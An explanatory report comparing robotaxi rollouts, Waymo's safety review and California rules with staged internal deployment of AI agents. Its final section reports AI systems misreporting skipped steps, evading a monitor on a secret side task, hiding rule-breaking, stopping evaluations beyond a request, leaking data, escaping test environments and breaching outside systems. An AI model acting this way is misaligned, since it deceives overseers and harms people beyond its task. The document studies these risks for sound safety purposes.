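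Other road users are exposed to Waymo's cars from the start. During the first phase, a specialist can brake if the car fails to detect a cyclist. From the first rider-only trip, the cyclist's safety depends on the driving system alone, just as it does after the public launch. Limiting rides to employees protects members of the public only from the risks of being passengers. The risk to everyone else depends on how well the cars drive and how many miles they cover, so if a fleet grows from 10 cars to 50, other road users face about five times as much robotaxi traffic, whoever is riding. In Denver, the removal of the specialist in July therefore mattered more to other road users than the public launch in September.

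Tesla admitted outside customers before it removed its human monitors. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 with at least 10 cars, invited riders and a safety monitor aboard, according to Dezeen's *Tesla launches robotaxi service in Austin with Model Y cars*. Seven months later, a month after announcing tests with empty cars, Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports. Only "a few" cars ran without monitors at first, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), but by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). This order lets a company learn how ordinary customers use the service while someone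 can still intervene. It also lets the company remove the monitor without also changing the passengers. But Tesla can use the supervised months to judge how the cars would do alone only if it works out what would have happened without the monitors. By early September, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 1 million unsupervised miles, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that distance would rule out only failures more common than one in 333,000 miles.

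### Twelve criteria for approving a release

Waymo reviews each release before it goes on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes this review in detail. The review covers a specific combination of software, hardware, vehicle, use, location and scale. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

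"Absence of unreasonable risk" is the standard definition of safety in the car industry. It allows for some *residual risk*, which is what remains after engineers have done what they can to reduce risk. The reviewers have to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, using twelve criteria that fall roughly into three groups.

| Question for the reviewers | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Has the company found and dealt with the hazards? | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management |
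| How well is the car likely to drive? | Collision avoidance testing, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, compliance with the rules of the road, interactions with vulnerable road users, high-severity assessment |
| Can the company detect and stop new problems after release? | Field safety |

The first group mostly concerns the company's own work. Engineers list what could go wrong, write requirements to prevent it and test each one. They judge every bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it has caused none. Any risk that stays above "very low" after they try to reduce it becomes an escalated issue, with a deadline and a formal review.

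In the second group, collision avoidance testing puts the system in situations where another road user causes the danger. Waymo compares the result with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Impeded progress covers cars that stop in bad places or get stuck. A car that stops whenever it is unsure might have few collisions of its own, but it could block an ambulance or cause someone else to crash.

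*Predicted collision risk* is an estimate of how many collisions the new release would have per million miles, at each level of severity. Waymo compares it with a rate for human drivers, adjusted to make the comparison fair. The estimate combines actual collisions with simulated ones based on close calls. If a specialist brakes to avoid a van, for example, engineers can simulate the same moment without the braking to see whether the car would have hit the van.

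This lets engineers allow for the specialists' help. Suppose specialists supervise 500,000 miles and take over 200 times. There are no actual collisions, but the simulations show that two of the takeovers prevented one. The predicted rate is then

2 / 0.5 = 4 collisions per million miles.

With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 14. Waymo's reviewers therefore also consider how confident they are in the comparison with human drivers and whether the new release does better than earlier ones. The simulation may also be wrong about what the van's driver would have done.

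Serious crashes are too rare to predict well in this way, so Waymo has a separate *high-severity assessment*. It covers situations that could badly injure someone, including ones no Waymo car has ever been in. Reviewers ask how many of the foreseeable situations the tests cover and how the car performs in them. They also look at how often engineers still discover new ones, since frequent discoveries suggest that many more remain. Li, Hays and colleagues reason similarly about coding agents.

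*Field safety* is the monitoring of cars in service for risks that nobody had identified or accepted. Staff can immediately suspend all or part of the service. Waymo also regularly evaluates the monitoring programme. Similarly, before giving an agent a new permission, an AI company could check that someone will notice misuse and can withdraw the permission.

### Who decides

Favarò and colleagues describe three tiers of decision-makers. Each method has an owner, a technical specialist who proposes targets and writes a report on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders from different parts of the company reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the final decision.

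The Safety Board also approves the targets before each evaluation. This makes it harder for the company to lower a target after a disappointing result or choose the measure that makes the release look best. OpenAI had no comparable target for sycophancy before its April 2025 update.

The decision-makers weigh the twelve criteria together, without a formula. One poor result seldom blocks a release by itself, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Relying on judgment is reasonable because nobody can reliably add a cybersecurity risk to a predicted collision rate, but it could let a company under commercial pressure talk itself into accepting a weak result. Waymo's main protection against this is a separate team that writes the *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the approval process works as intended. Another reviewer checks that team's work, but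 the reviewer and the team are also inside Waymo.

The paper contains no numerical targets. The threshold in its high-severity criterion is written as "X%". Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they refer to other Waymo papers for some of the methods. Outsiders can therefore see which criteria Waymo applies to a release, but they can't tell what results it requires or how narrowly a release passed. The paper doesn't report results for any actual release, such as the one Waymo used in Denver.

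### Limiting a release after approval

When the Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how Waymo may introduce it. The Board can limit the operational design domain, for example by excluding dense fog, and set a schedule for installing the release across the fleet and in each city. It can also cap the fleet's total miles and allot fewer of them to cities where heavy rain is more common or where the company is less sure of the conditions.

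A mileage cap limits harm directly, though it doesn't make any single mile safer. Suppose the reviewers expect one serious crash in 10 million miles but can't exclude a rate five times as high. They should then expect 0.1 to 0.5 serious crashes under a cap of 1 million miles, and 2 to 10 under a cap of 20 million. With a cap, the company has to review the results before the possible harm grows. A cap can also keep a growing fleet from passing its confidence horizon before the next review. A company could cap the number of tasks an agent performs for the same reason.

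The phased release then tests the predictions. Suppose Waymo predicts 20 minor collisions in the first million miles and counts 35. If the prediction were right, a count that high would occur in only about one in 700 such periods, so engineers would have good reason to stop and find out what they had misjudged. The same million miles would probably contain no serious crash even if the rate were five times what the reviewers expected. Checking a prediction about common events can therefore reveal a mistake during a short stage with no serious crashes. However, a correct forecast of minor collisions doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of deadly ones.

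Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts for ChatGPT in much the same way. A company with an email agent could predict how often users will cancel the agent's messages or restore something it deleted. The company would have to write the prediction down before the rollout, because almost any rate can seem normal afterwards.

In many software rollouts, the main evidence that a change is good enough is a stage that passes without problems. This works for common, reversible faults, but it would not have worked for serious crashes in Denver. Even if 50 cars had each driven 100 miles a day for eight weeks, employee rides would have covered only 280,000 miles. If no serious crash had occurred, Waymo could have ruled out only rates above about one per 93,000 miles, while fatal crashes in the United States happen about once per 100 million miles. Most of the evidence that the cars were safe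 enough therefore had to exist before employee rides began.

Much of that evidence nevertheless came from earlier rollouts. The review uses data from previous releases if the data are still relevant to the new one, so a cautious launch in one city provides some of the evidence for launching in the next. An AI company introducing its first agent has no such record. Predictions also help only with problems that somebody has thought of, and some of Waymo's failures, such as those involving school buses, became apparent only after public service had begun.

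### California's separate permits

Waymo also needs regulators' approval in California, its home state. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and how driverless cars may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately regulates robotaxi companies that carry passengers. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a sequence in which a company tests with a driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows members of the public to ride during testing only if the company receives no payment.

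The rules set a minimum number of test miles for each step. The table gives these minimums for ordinary cars without a driver. It also gives the failure rates that the rule of three would exclude with 95% confidence if a given kind of failure never occurred in those miles.

| Permission the company wants | Miles it must test first | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a test driver | Above 1 in 16,700 miles |
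| Commercial deployment | Another 50,000 without a test driver | Above 1 in 16,700 miles |
| Certain changes to a deployed service | 25,000, with or without a test driver | Above 1 in 8,300 miles |

These are very loose limits for serious crashes. A driving system 100 times as likely as the average American driver to have a fatal crash would have about a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. The minimum for heavy trucks is 500,000 miles in each phase, but that still excludes only crash rates above one per 167,000 miles.

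The company must spread its test miles throughout the intended domain, which leaves even less evidence about any one condition. If 2% of the miles are in heavy rain, there are only 1,000 rainy miles, and a record with no failures rules out only failure rates above about one per 333 miles. In the first phase, a test driver may also prevent crashes that the company needs to know about.

The minimum is better understood as a condition for applying. It ensures that a company has some experience of the roads it wants to use, and it produces data on events more common than crashes, such as hard braking and cars getting stuck, which the company must report. The company must also submit a safety case. To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must conclude that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points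 out that the rules don't define this term. Like Waymo's Safety Board, the DMV decides without a published threshold, but it doesn't profit from approving a system.

### Permission to widen the domain

A deployment permit covers a stated domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven kinds of change that need approval in advance:

- a different level of automation
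- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

For each of these, the company has to update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles in the proposed domain. Under comparable rules, giving an email agent permission to delete messages would require a new application.

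Waymo went through an earlier version of this process before it opened in San Diego. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a larger domain that included San Diego, Sacramento and the Ojai vehicle. Waymo then needed CPUC approval for an updated passenger safety plan, which it submitted on 28 January 2026 with *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The first public riders in San Diego got access in September 2026, on the same day as those in Denver.

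The domain approved in Waymo's DMV permit is much wider than the service the company offers on a given day. It already included freeways, every speed limit, rain, fog and all hours of the day. Waymo can exclude any of these conditions from its service and add them later at its own pace, without asking the DMV again.

If problems appear, the DMV can also reverse a step by reducing a company's fleet, area or hours, or by requiring a test driver in the car again. The company has to show that it has dealt with the problem before the DMV lifts the restriction.

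The seven changes don't include software updates or a larger fleet. Waymo can therefore install new driving software in every car without new test miles for the state, as long as the cars stay within the approved domain. For software updates and fleet growth, the public depends on Waymo's internal review and mileage caps. The same gap would matter more for AI agents, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent without changing its tools or permissions.

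## School buses, a blackout and closed freeways: what Waymo's phases did not reveal

Waymo's best-documented failure began in August 2025, when a software update caused some of its cars to drive past stopped school buses in cities where they were already carrying the public. A blackout that December and a series of closed freeway lanes in 2026 exposed other problems that had not appeared in earlier phases. By Waymo's figures, its cars have still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

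### Why the cars passed school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. It also passed the bus's extended stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the incident.

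Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The 20 August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature's earlier record was not evidence of how it would behave with the new predictions.

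The employee phases in Atlanta and Austin could not have revealed this fault, because Waymo had opened both cities to the public before the software existed. The software did reach the fleet gradually, and most cars had it by mid-September. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September.

Even an employee phase with the faulty software might well have been clean. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no citation in the 280,000 miles imagined earlier for Denver's employee phase is

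exp(−280,000 / 1,200,000) ≈ 0.79.

That assumes schools are open, but much of Denver's employee phase fell in the summer holidays. Even in term time, a car meets a loading bus only at certain hours and on certain streets, and employees may seldom ride there at 7:30 a.m. Driving more miles at midnight adds no evidence about how the cars handle school buses. A company can get that evidence much faster by sending cars along school routes at bus times, with a specialist at the wheel.

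### Checking whether the fix worked

Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to issue a *recall*, a formal declaration of a safety defect. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. A parking lot is a good place to check that a car recognises different models of bus, but it may not reproduce the traffic in which the software determines that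 the car is in the way.

A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

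This would have happened even if the November fix worked as Waymo intended. To know whether a fix has solved the problem, engineers therefore have to count every illegal pass, whatever its cause. In this case they also had to check the help humans provided.

A fleet also has to drive many miles without a violation before there is good evidence that a fix worked. If the old rate was one citation per 1.2 million miles, then by the rule of three it takes 3.6 million miles without a citation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen. Showing that it has fallen by nine tenths takes 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks of term time at two million miles a week. When the Safety Board met on 2 December, the whole fleet had used the corrected software for 15 days, including the Thanksgiving holiday. By then the citations alone were weak evidence, but Waymo also had its own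 monitoring, which can detect violations that nobody fines.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The problem therefore persisted, but the fix may still have reduced it, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks. For example, if there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 20 school weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by about a third. If the fleet also grew, the rate per vehicle would have fallen further.

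Outsiders can't do this calculation with the actual figures because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Public counts differ, partly because some cover citations and others cover violations seen on video. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes a school summer holiday, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

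While the fix was still in doubt, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving when its buses were busiest, about four hours in the morning and four in the afternoon. Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Putting specialists back in the cars for those hours would have been a useful compromise, because they could have braked when necessary while Waymo gathered evidence about the new software.

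Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. On 12 January, five other vehicles went past the same bus. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that total, so its cars did worse than the human drivers around them only if they accounted for less than 0.3% of encounters with stopped buses in Austin. Waymo's Safety Board considered human violation rates and still decided to recall the software.

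### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sat at intersections with their hazard lights on, and the company halted service until the next day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

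A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that during a blackout each car asks for help once in every 10 minutes of driving, and that 20 assistants each answer two requests a minute. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute, which is enough to keep

40 × 10 = 400 cars

moving. A fleet of 50 cars makes only five requests a minute and gets an answer almost at once. In a fleet of 800 cars, about half are standing still at any moment. Each car drives for 10 minutes, then waits for 10.

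The real delays may have been worse than such a model predicts. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car may have been useless until another car moved. Smith also speculated that poor handling of the queue could have lengthened the delays.

A small fleet can't show this failure unless it also has very few assistants. A pilot of 40 cars would also get stuck if it had only one assistant, the same ratio as in the larger fleet, but a company starting out will usually have staff to spare. Even if 20 of the pilot's cars did stop, they would be a nuisance but wouldn't jam a city as 400 can.

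Expanding to the full fleet isn't enough to reveal the problem either. If each car normally requests help once every 200 minutes, 800 cars make four requests a minute and the assistants are idle most of the time. The backlog appears only when one event makes many cars request help at once. Such an event breaks the assumption behind the rule of three that one task's failure doesn't affect another's.

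Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the assistants' workload by reducing supervision, so Waymo needs evidence that cars cross safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence, but a person had confirmed an unknown share of them. Engineers could test the assistants' capacity separately by sending them simulated requests from a thousand cars.

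Customer-service agents can create the same bottleneck. If Nubank's delivery-tracking system failed while its support agent handled 1% of traffic, the human staff who take over difficult cases would get a few extra customers. At full release, they would get every customer affected by the failure.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University, both specialists in autonomous vehicles, told Reuters that robotaxi companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time. California's April 2026 rules did not include such a requirement.

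### Closed freeway lanes

In January 2024, Waymo announced that employees would begin riding on Phoenix freeways with no specialist in the car. Public freeway rides began in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, as Knutsson reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The employee phase therefore lasted well over a year, far longer than the eight weeks in Denver.

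Even so, problems with closed roads became apparent within months of the public launch. The spring events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn events come mainly from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
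|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | | Installed new software, and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
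| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped all freeway driving on 18 November, after California had banned it |

The day after the last of these incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic in a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The California DMV then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected in software. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn lane incidents.

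Unlike the school-bus fault, this one may have been present throughout the employee phase. The June recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so Waymo evidently did not trace the problem to one update. It said that in the May events the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The employee phase presumably gave Waymo plenty of practice at merging, changing lanes and driving at high speed. It offered much less experience of closures, which are temporary and differ from one site to the next. For this fault, the number of separate closures a fleet has met is a better measure of experience than its miles. A few employee cars could drive a long way and meet few confusing closures, while a large public fleet will meet many more and may send several cars into the same one before anybody intervenes. The 13 spring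 events happened on only three dates, so several cars probably made the same mistake at the same place.

Police hand signals are rare for a similar reason. Officers usually direct traffic when something else has gone wrong, as they did during the blackout.

Each of Waymo's repairs fixed part of the problem, but cars entered closed lanes again after each one. The April measures were meant to improve the response to planned closures, but the May incidents involved cones in a neighbouring lane. The June software improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. New incidents occurred within three days of the 6 November update. As with the school buses, a few clean weeks after a repair could easily mean only that no car had met a kind of closure the software still handled badly.

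Waymo is now keeping its cars off freeways, the only remedy that doesn't depend on the software recognising a closure. This also stops Waymo from collecting evidence from driverless freeway trips, so it will need specialists, closed tracks or simulation to show that its next repair works.

### How the average can still be good

In September 2026, Waymo published a comparison with human drivers based on more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. It estimated that its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. It also estimated 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

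The method compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars were in, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes. With an 82% reduction, that means about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, or 3.8 and 0.68 per million miles.

Waymo calculated these figures for its own cars, and the result depends on its estimate for human drivers. But that estimate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. If human drivers on these roads had 30% fewer injury crashes than Waymo assumes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Chance also has little effect, because the count includes about 185 crashes. The result is strong evidence that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do in ordinary city driving.

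The data are weaker evidence about deaths. Even 270 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out only fatal crash rates above one per 90 million miles, which is close to the national average. The data also end before the autumn's freeway incidents and leave out Waymo's newest cities.

The failures in this section hardly affect the comparison, because it counts crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and a car that blocks a street during a blackout hasn't crashed, though it might delay an ambulance.

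Even a condition that does cause crashes can disappear in the average if it is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of Waymo's miles were near freeway construction, and that its cars were 20 times as likely as a human driver to have an injury crash there. If they kept their present rate of 0.68 everywhere else, the overall rate per million miles would be

0.999 × 0.68 + 0.001 × (20 × 3.8) ≈ 0.76.

That is 80% below the human rate instead of 82%. The factor of 20 is invented, but it shows that a fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be much more dangerous to road workers. The average is a reasonable basis for deciding to keep robotaxis in a city, but deciding to let them onto freeways requires figures for freeways, including the closed lanes.

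### Who noticed the failures

Waymo's own monitoring found a school-bus incident on 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from the press. The document opening its investigation lists one media report and no report from the manufacturer. NHTSA judged earlier incidents likely because the fleet drove so much.

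Austin's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who ignored the stop arm. Its bus drivers had not reported any violations by Waymo, but the district's police found some when they reviewed the video after hearing about the Atlanta case. The district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, before Waymo had installed the new software widely, so something other than that software may have caused some of the violations.

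Because finding violations depended so much on those cameras, Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably "the tip of an iceberg". That seems likely for districts without cameras, though Waymo may know of violations there from its own sensors. A city may have few reports because the cars behave well or because nobody is recording them.

When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing what Waymo reported as minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required federal crash report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a crash report, so the public learned of these near misses from parents, schools and journalists.

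Defect reports supply some of the missing information. Once Waymo decided on a recall, it had to give NHTSA a dated account of what happened, how many vehicles had the fault and how it would repair them, and NHTSA published it. Outsiders can therefore see which incidents came after each repair. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts of GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's bugs, but they chose what to include.

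A company that releases an email agent could also make it easier for outsiders to report failures. The person who receives a confidential file by mistake is usually not a customer, and may be the only one who knows about the error. Each message the agent sends could include a short notice with an address for reporting errors.

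## Employees as first users: robotaxi companies and AI laboratories compared

In each new city, Waymo's employees are the first people to ride without a specialist in the car. AI laboratories also give new agents to their staff before releasing them to customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this internal stage in unusual detail for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's staff started using the model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the document.

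### What employees add

An employee who notices a fault can often tell the engineer responsible the same day and try the repaired version soon after. Employees also put up with faults that would drive customers away, so they keep reporting problems after the first one.

Some employees at AI laboratories are experts who can explain what is wrong with a model, whereas a customer's thumbs-down records only that the customer was annoyed. Anthropic's staff complained that early versions of Mythos Preview wrote so densely about technical subjects that even specialists struggled to follow. They also found that the final version sometimes kept working on a task when it should have stopped and waited for a person.

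A laboratory can also study its staff's sessions closely. Anthropic monitored these sessions automatically and used those in which the model had behaved badly as starting points for new tests. It changed the model's training several times in response to what it found.

Robotaxi companies can get some of this from volunteers. Waymo said its Phoenix riders and the San Francisco residents who rode with specialists had shaped the service.

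### What employees distort

Employees are a small group of testers, and their circumstances may be similar. If 400 employees test an email agent on mailboxes that the IT department set up the same way, they test little more than one mailbox configuration, even if they find no problems.

Employees also use these products differently from customers. Staff at an AI laboratory spend much of their time on programming and research, while a customer may want help managing a bakery's orders or going through a divorce. Similarly, a robotaxi company learns little from employees' repeated trips to the office about how its cars would pick someone up outside a stadium after a match.

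Employees are also good at avoiding trouble. People who know how an agent works tend to word requests clearly, avoid fragile features and restart sessions that are going wrong, often without noticing. A company can reduce this effect by having staff enter real customers' requests word for word.

Loyalty is harder to correct for. An employee may hesitate to report a fault that would delay a colleague's launch. Anonymous reporting would help, but the company also has to act on the reports. OpenAI did not do so when its expert testers had doubts about the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

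### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. With Mythos Preview, it kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and similar internal tools for 24 hours. A small group of specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks at the same time. The checks included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), which it refused to do.

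The group found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and research leaders agreed to let staff use it. The review did find that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped. It was also better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor noticing.

Staff use then led to a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One version posted an employee's technical material on a public web page. When a researcher asked another to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation running at the company. In a few cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff, and that the review caught none of the most concerning behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's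 *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the introduction of the review an important detail that others had overlooked.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the misses. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in long sessions, which are hard to simulate. A small group also can't try as many kinds of work as a whole company, and a 24-hour limit encourages people to look for obvious failures.

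Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of exactly one in 500,000, a test of 100,000 ordinary responses would have had only an 18% chance of including a case. A 95% chance would have required 1.5 million responses. Tests designed to provoke dishonesty can find it sooner, but only if the testers think of the right situations.

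Internal use can supply numbers that large because a few thousand people can run many tasks. Anthropic reports finding clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions, which implies that it monitored over a million. By contrast, a small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. Someone who saw only the pilot's results would not have known what was happening inside Anthropic.

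Anthropic also reports that models can show signs of recognising that they are being evaluated, so good behaviour in an early stage may not carry over to later use.

### Wider permissions inside the company

A robotaxi carrying an employee drives the same streets under the same traffic laws as one carrying a customer. An agent inside a laboratory, however, may have access to the company's code, unpublished research and computing clusters, which no customer could give it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, for coding, generating data and other agent work. It considered the risk that the model might alter the results of AI safety research, even by accident. Such an error could affect decisions about later models.

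Anthropic's employees gave Mythos Preview wider permissions than earlier models and supervised it less, because it was more reliable. Anthropic compares this to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can still put clients in more danger by taking them on harder climbs. The model had a wider scope with employees, its first users, than with the outside partners who got it in April. The partners could use it only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do lasting harm.

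A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a laboratory's staff give an agent 50,000 tasks a day and its customers later give it 5 million, with the same failure rate. If the average failure inside the company does 1,000 times as much damage, the internal stage does

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

times as much harm per day, despite having 1% of the tasks. The factor of 1,000 is invented, and some customers also give agents dangerous permissions, as PocketOS did.

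Internal versions may also run with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of the two models involved was for internal research only, and the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Some safeguards were off for the test, and OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Because this was a test of hacking ability, not everyday staff work, it is weak evidence about how often ordinary internal use goes wrong, but it shows that a model can seriously harm outsiders before any customer has it.

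### People who never agreed to take part

Employees who ride in a robotaxi or use a new agent have at least some idea that they are testing it, but a cyclist beside the car has not agreed to take part in the test.

Who an agent puts at risk depends on what it can reach. Those at risk include colleagues, such as those whose evaluations Mythos Preview stopped, and sometimes outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests by an outside organisation, where internet access had been left open by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI announced that breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted on GitHub.

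Bystanders can often see a robotaxi make a mistake, and a school bus's camera may record it, but people whose data an internal agent leaks may never find out, because they don't know the agent exists.

### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI, applies most of its rules on internal use to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company and how they manage the risk that it gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to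 the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

The public sees little of this. Developers submit the summaries confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They have to publish a report on a new model only when they deploy it, which the law defines as giving it to third parties.

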